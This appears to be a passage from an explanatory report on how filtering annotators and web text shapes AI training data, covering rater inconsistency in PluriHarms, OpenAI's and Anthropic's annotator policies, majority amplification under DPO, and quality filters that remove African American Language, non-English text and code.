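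Even researchers can find it hard to recognise an inconsistency. In another dataset, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request that the researchers considered equivalent. But on average people rated the first request 15 points higher than the second. They may have seen a real difference, in which case some of the apparent inconsistency was disagreement with the researchers.

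These causes call for different treatments. Removing a non-attitude loses nothing, while an opinion formed on the spot may still deserve a reduced weight. Other annotators may have firm opinions but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both will answer repeated questions consistently. Conditioning a reward model on their identities will preserve the misunderstanding, whereas a clearer definition of "helpful" would remove it. An "unsure" button would also let people with no opinion say so instead of inventing one.

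### What happened when inconsistent raters were removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, but the details in their appendix support smaller effects.

The test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person an inconsistency score and split the raters at the median. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the boundary between harmless and harmful.

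Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The headline figure probably comes from adding these to get 28 changes, or 18.7% of the prompts, but neither filter alone changed that many. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The paper analyses two datasets, but the removal test used only this one.

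The inconsistency score is also open to question. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers grouped prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one person rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95, because the prompts range from a request for support to a request for a method. Another person rates all five at 95. The first person may be drawing finer distinctions, but will tend to get a worse score.

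People who consider an entire subject harmful will give high ratings that vary little within it. This could help explain why people with higher inconsistency scores gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65.

Li and colleagues had also chosen the prompts to provoke disagreement. They aimed for 64% of them to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a few votes can change a verdict. Filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

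The experiment shows that removing raters can shift labels in one direction. Keeping only raters with low inconsistency scores would make the labels stricter. The experiment doesn't show that stricter labels are better, because the dataset has no correct ratings to compare them with, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings.

There was also little sign that the filter would remove a particular demographic group. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The filter would mainly remove lenient raters.

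A demographically balanced group of annotators would therefore not guarantee a balance of opinion. In Li and colleagues' analysis, people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

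### Two policies for choosing annotators

Two projects from 2022 took opposite approaches to annotators who disagree. Coyne relates this difference to what each company wanted its annotators to do.

When OpenAI hired annotators to help train InstructGPT, a language model designed to follow instructions, it tested candidates partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% as a soft minimum. The researchers stated openly that "we are aligning to our preferences". Coyne calls this the extension model, because the annotators extend the designers' judgement. This policy treats an annotator who agrees 68% of the time as unsuitable, whether they are careless or hold different opinions. Someone with a 5% error rate would reach 75% only if their opinion differed from the researchers' on no more than 22% of items.

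When Anthropic was training an assistant to be helpful and harmless, it selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Anthropic hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classes this as the evidence model, because the annotators supply information the designers lack.

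Anthropic's policy would probably keep both annotators from the example, so it preserves more opinions but also more mistakes. The project produced HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Wang and colleagues' reward models scored the rejected response higher in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those pairs may reflect differences of opinion that Anthropic chose not to remove.

Either policy can be reasonable. OpenAI's makes it clear that the company is responsible for the standard, and a consistent standard is easier to learn. Anthropic's is better for discovering harms that the designers have not thought of. Neither policy gives the public authority over the model. Coyne argues that such authority would require the company to accept the decisions of a representative sample even when the company disagreed.

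Neither company followed one model completely. OpenAI also asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that it wanted their knowledge as well as their agreement. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its workers in a chat channel, which may have brought their judgements closer to its own. Coyne considers such mixtures most troubling when a company presents its labels as the independent judgement of experts or the public, because the company then appears less responsible for a result it still controls.

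Coyne recommends choosing a policy for each kind of question. Experts are suited to questions of fact. Questions about community standards should go to a representative group, and a low agreement score within that group may accurately reflect a divided community. When the question is whether a response could cause harm, including many different kinds of people may matter more than matching their shares of the population, because the people a response would affect may notice dangers that others miss.

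### What each strategy does with a minority view

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators share the majority view and the other 30 resemble the careful annotator in the first example. The minority disagree with the majority about the same 30% of comments, which the minority consider harmful and the majority consider harmless. The table shows the proportion of "harmful" labels that a model would learn for these disputed comments if we ignore occasional mistakes.

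| Treatment | "Harmful" on disputed comments |
|---|---|
| All labels at equal weight | 30% |
| Filtering out annotators with low agreement | 0% |
| Weighting annotators by agreement | 15% |
| Conditioning, majority view requested | 0% |
| Conditioning, minority view requested | 100% |
| Conditioning, averaged over all annotators | 30% |

Filtering deletes the minority view. Weighting gives majority annotators a weight of 0.9 and minority annotators a weight of 0.36, so the minority has 15% of the influence despite being 30% of the annotators. Conditioning preserves both views, but somebody has to decide which one to request, even with the annotator-conditioned reward models described earlier.

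Even when every label has equal weight, the minority may not affect what the model does. A classifier that returns the more common label will call all the disputed comments harmless. Preference training can have nearly the same effect. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. The model that maximizes the objective from which DPO is derived has odds of (7/3)^(1/β) to 1 of giving A, where β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. It gives A 70% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

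A developer who wants the minority's preference to appear in the output therefore has to change the training objective or condition the model on whose preference to follow, because treating the labels more carefully is not enough.

### Dialect and language in web text

Text filters can exclude people in a similar way. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. They used a classifier to select equal numbers of web documents in this variety and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters scored the African American Language documents lower on average, so those filters are more likely to remove them.

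C4, a widely used collection of web text, was built with a simpler filter that removed every page containing a word from a block list. According to Deas and colleagues' figures, the filter reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, but reduced the number classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%.

But the classifier is a weak point in both comparisons. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the C4 documents. They found recognisable features of it in 45% of documents the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The test of 16 filters used documents from a different collection, with a probability of at least 80%. If as many of these were false matches, the filters may have given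 the documents low scores partly because many were junk.

Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on conversations, song lyrics and tweets in African American Language. Most filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. This suggests that the filters do not reject the dialect uniformly, but the test did not include similar conversations in mainstream English.

Keeping more of this web text would not necessarily represent speakers of African American Language better. The three native speakers thought 51% of the filtered C4 documents with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts that imitated it. Transcripts of natural conversation are rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. The three also showed almost no agreement about which texts reinforced stereotypes,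 so a developer who judged annotators by their agreement would have considered them unreliable.

Conditioning might suit dialects better than filtering. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English, but those users still need the chatbot to understand them. A model trained on text with dialect markers could learn to understand African American Language without using it unless asked. However, if the only marker were a score from a biased quality filter, asking for high-quality text would also mean asking for White Mainstream English.

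Language filters can remove much more. The English filter that Mohri and colleagues tested discarded nearly three-quarters of their web sample. Such a filter removes what people have written in other languages about their own history, food and customs.

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 datasets for training models that process both images and text, and scored each exchange for qualities such as relevance and formatting. Keeping the collection broad gave better results than filtering it aggressively by these scores. The paper did not test cultural knowledge separately, so this is only indirect evidence about what a model would lose under an English-only filter.

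### Quality filters and computer code

A filter can also reduce coverage of a subject nobody meant to remove. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* reports how many code-related documents remained when different methods selected 40% of about 30 million web pages.

| Selection method | Code-related documents kept |
|---|---|
| Selection for diversity | 1,879 |
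| DCLM filter | 1,544 |
| NemoCurator filter | 1,378 |
| Random | 1,003 |
| QuRater filter | 837 |
| Dolma 3 filter | 712 |

The popular DCLM filter kept 54% more code-related documents than random selection, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it starved the data of code. However, it kept 18% fewer than selection for diversity, and two of the other filters kept fewer than random selection. All of these counts are tiny compared with the 12 million pages selected, and they come from a simple automatic classifier.

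Models trained on the selected text showed a similar pattern. They needed 2.56 bits to encode each byte of code when trained on the diverse selection, 2.67 with the DCLM filter and 2.73 with random text (lower is better). Making code 30% of the training data helped far more than changing the web filter, reducing the figures for the diverse selection and the DCLM filter to 0.62 and 0.64. The DCLM filter, however, gave the best average on seven tests of language understanding, at 50.2% compared with 48.9% for the diverse selection.

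### Selecting for diversity as well as quality

Ordinary filters score each document separately, so they can select thousands of similar pages. Diversity-aware selection also considers what the developer has already chosen. The method in the code experiment represents each document by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes its content. It then works as follows:

1. Select a few documents at random.
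2. Find the main directions in which the embeddings of the selected documents point, and calculate each direction's share, σᵢ².
3. Give every remaining document the score Σᵢ zᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ), where zᵢ measures how far its embedding points in direction i and λ is a small constant.
4. Add the documents with the highest scores and return to step 2 until there are enough.

Suppose that news, recipes and code each had their own direction, with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. If λ is negligible, a page of only news scores about 1.1, a recipe scores 11 and a page of code scores 100, so the method chooses code first. Once code makes up 10% of the selection, another page of it scores 10.

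This approach has a weakness similar to that of agreement scores. A page can be unusual because it covers a neglected subject or because it is junk, and the diversity score does not distinguish between the two cases. The researchers removed duplicates and applied simple filters before using the score.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, reduce this risk by selecting for quality and diversity together. Their method looks for the set of documents that maximises

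α ln Q + (1 − α) ln D,

where Q is the average quality score, D measures diversity and α sets the balance between them. D is roughly the number of different kinds of document in the set. Two unrelated kinds in equal numbers give D = 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives D = 1.4. The method treats two documents as similar if training on them would change a small language model in similar ways.

They applied each selection method to two web collections, DCLM and FineWeb, and trained models of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

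| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting documents for quality and diversity together worked best on both collections, although their average quality score was lower than that of documents selected for quality alone. The gains over the quality filter were small, at one to two points, but they suggest that a developer can keep more varied text without giving up benchmark performance.

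All ten benchmarks were in English, and the study did not measure how well the models handled dialects or minority opinions. A dialect that differs from mainstream English in only a few constructions might not look unusual enough to receive a high diversity score. Developers who want to preserve such a dialect need to measure how much of it remains after each filter and test the finished model on it.

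Developers can make a similar check when they remove annotators, by comparing the average answers to the same questions before and after. If the average moves in one direction, as it did towards stricter ratings in PluriHarms, the filter has changed whose opinions the labels represent. Developers should then look at the removed answers before training on the rest.
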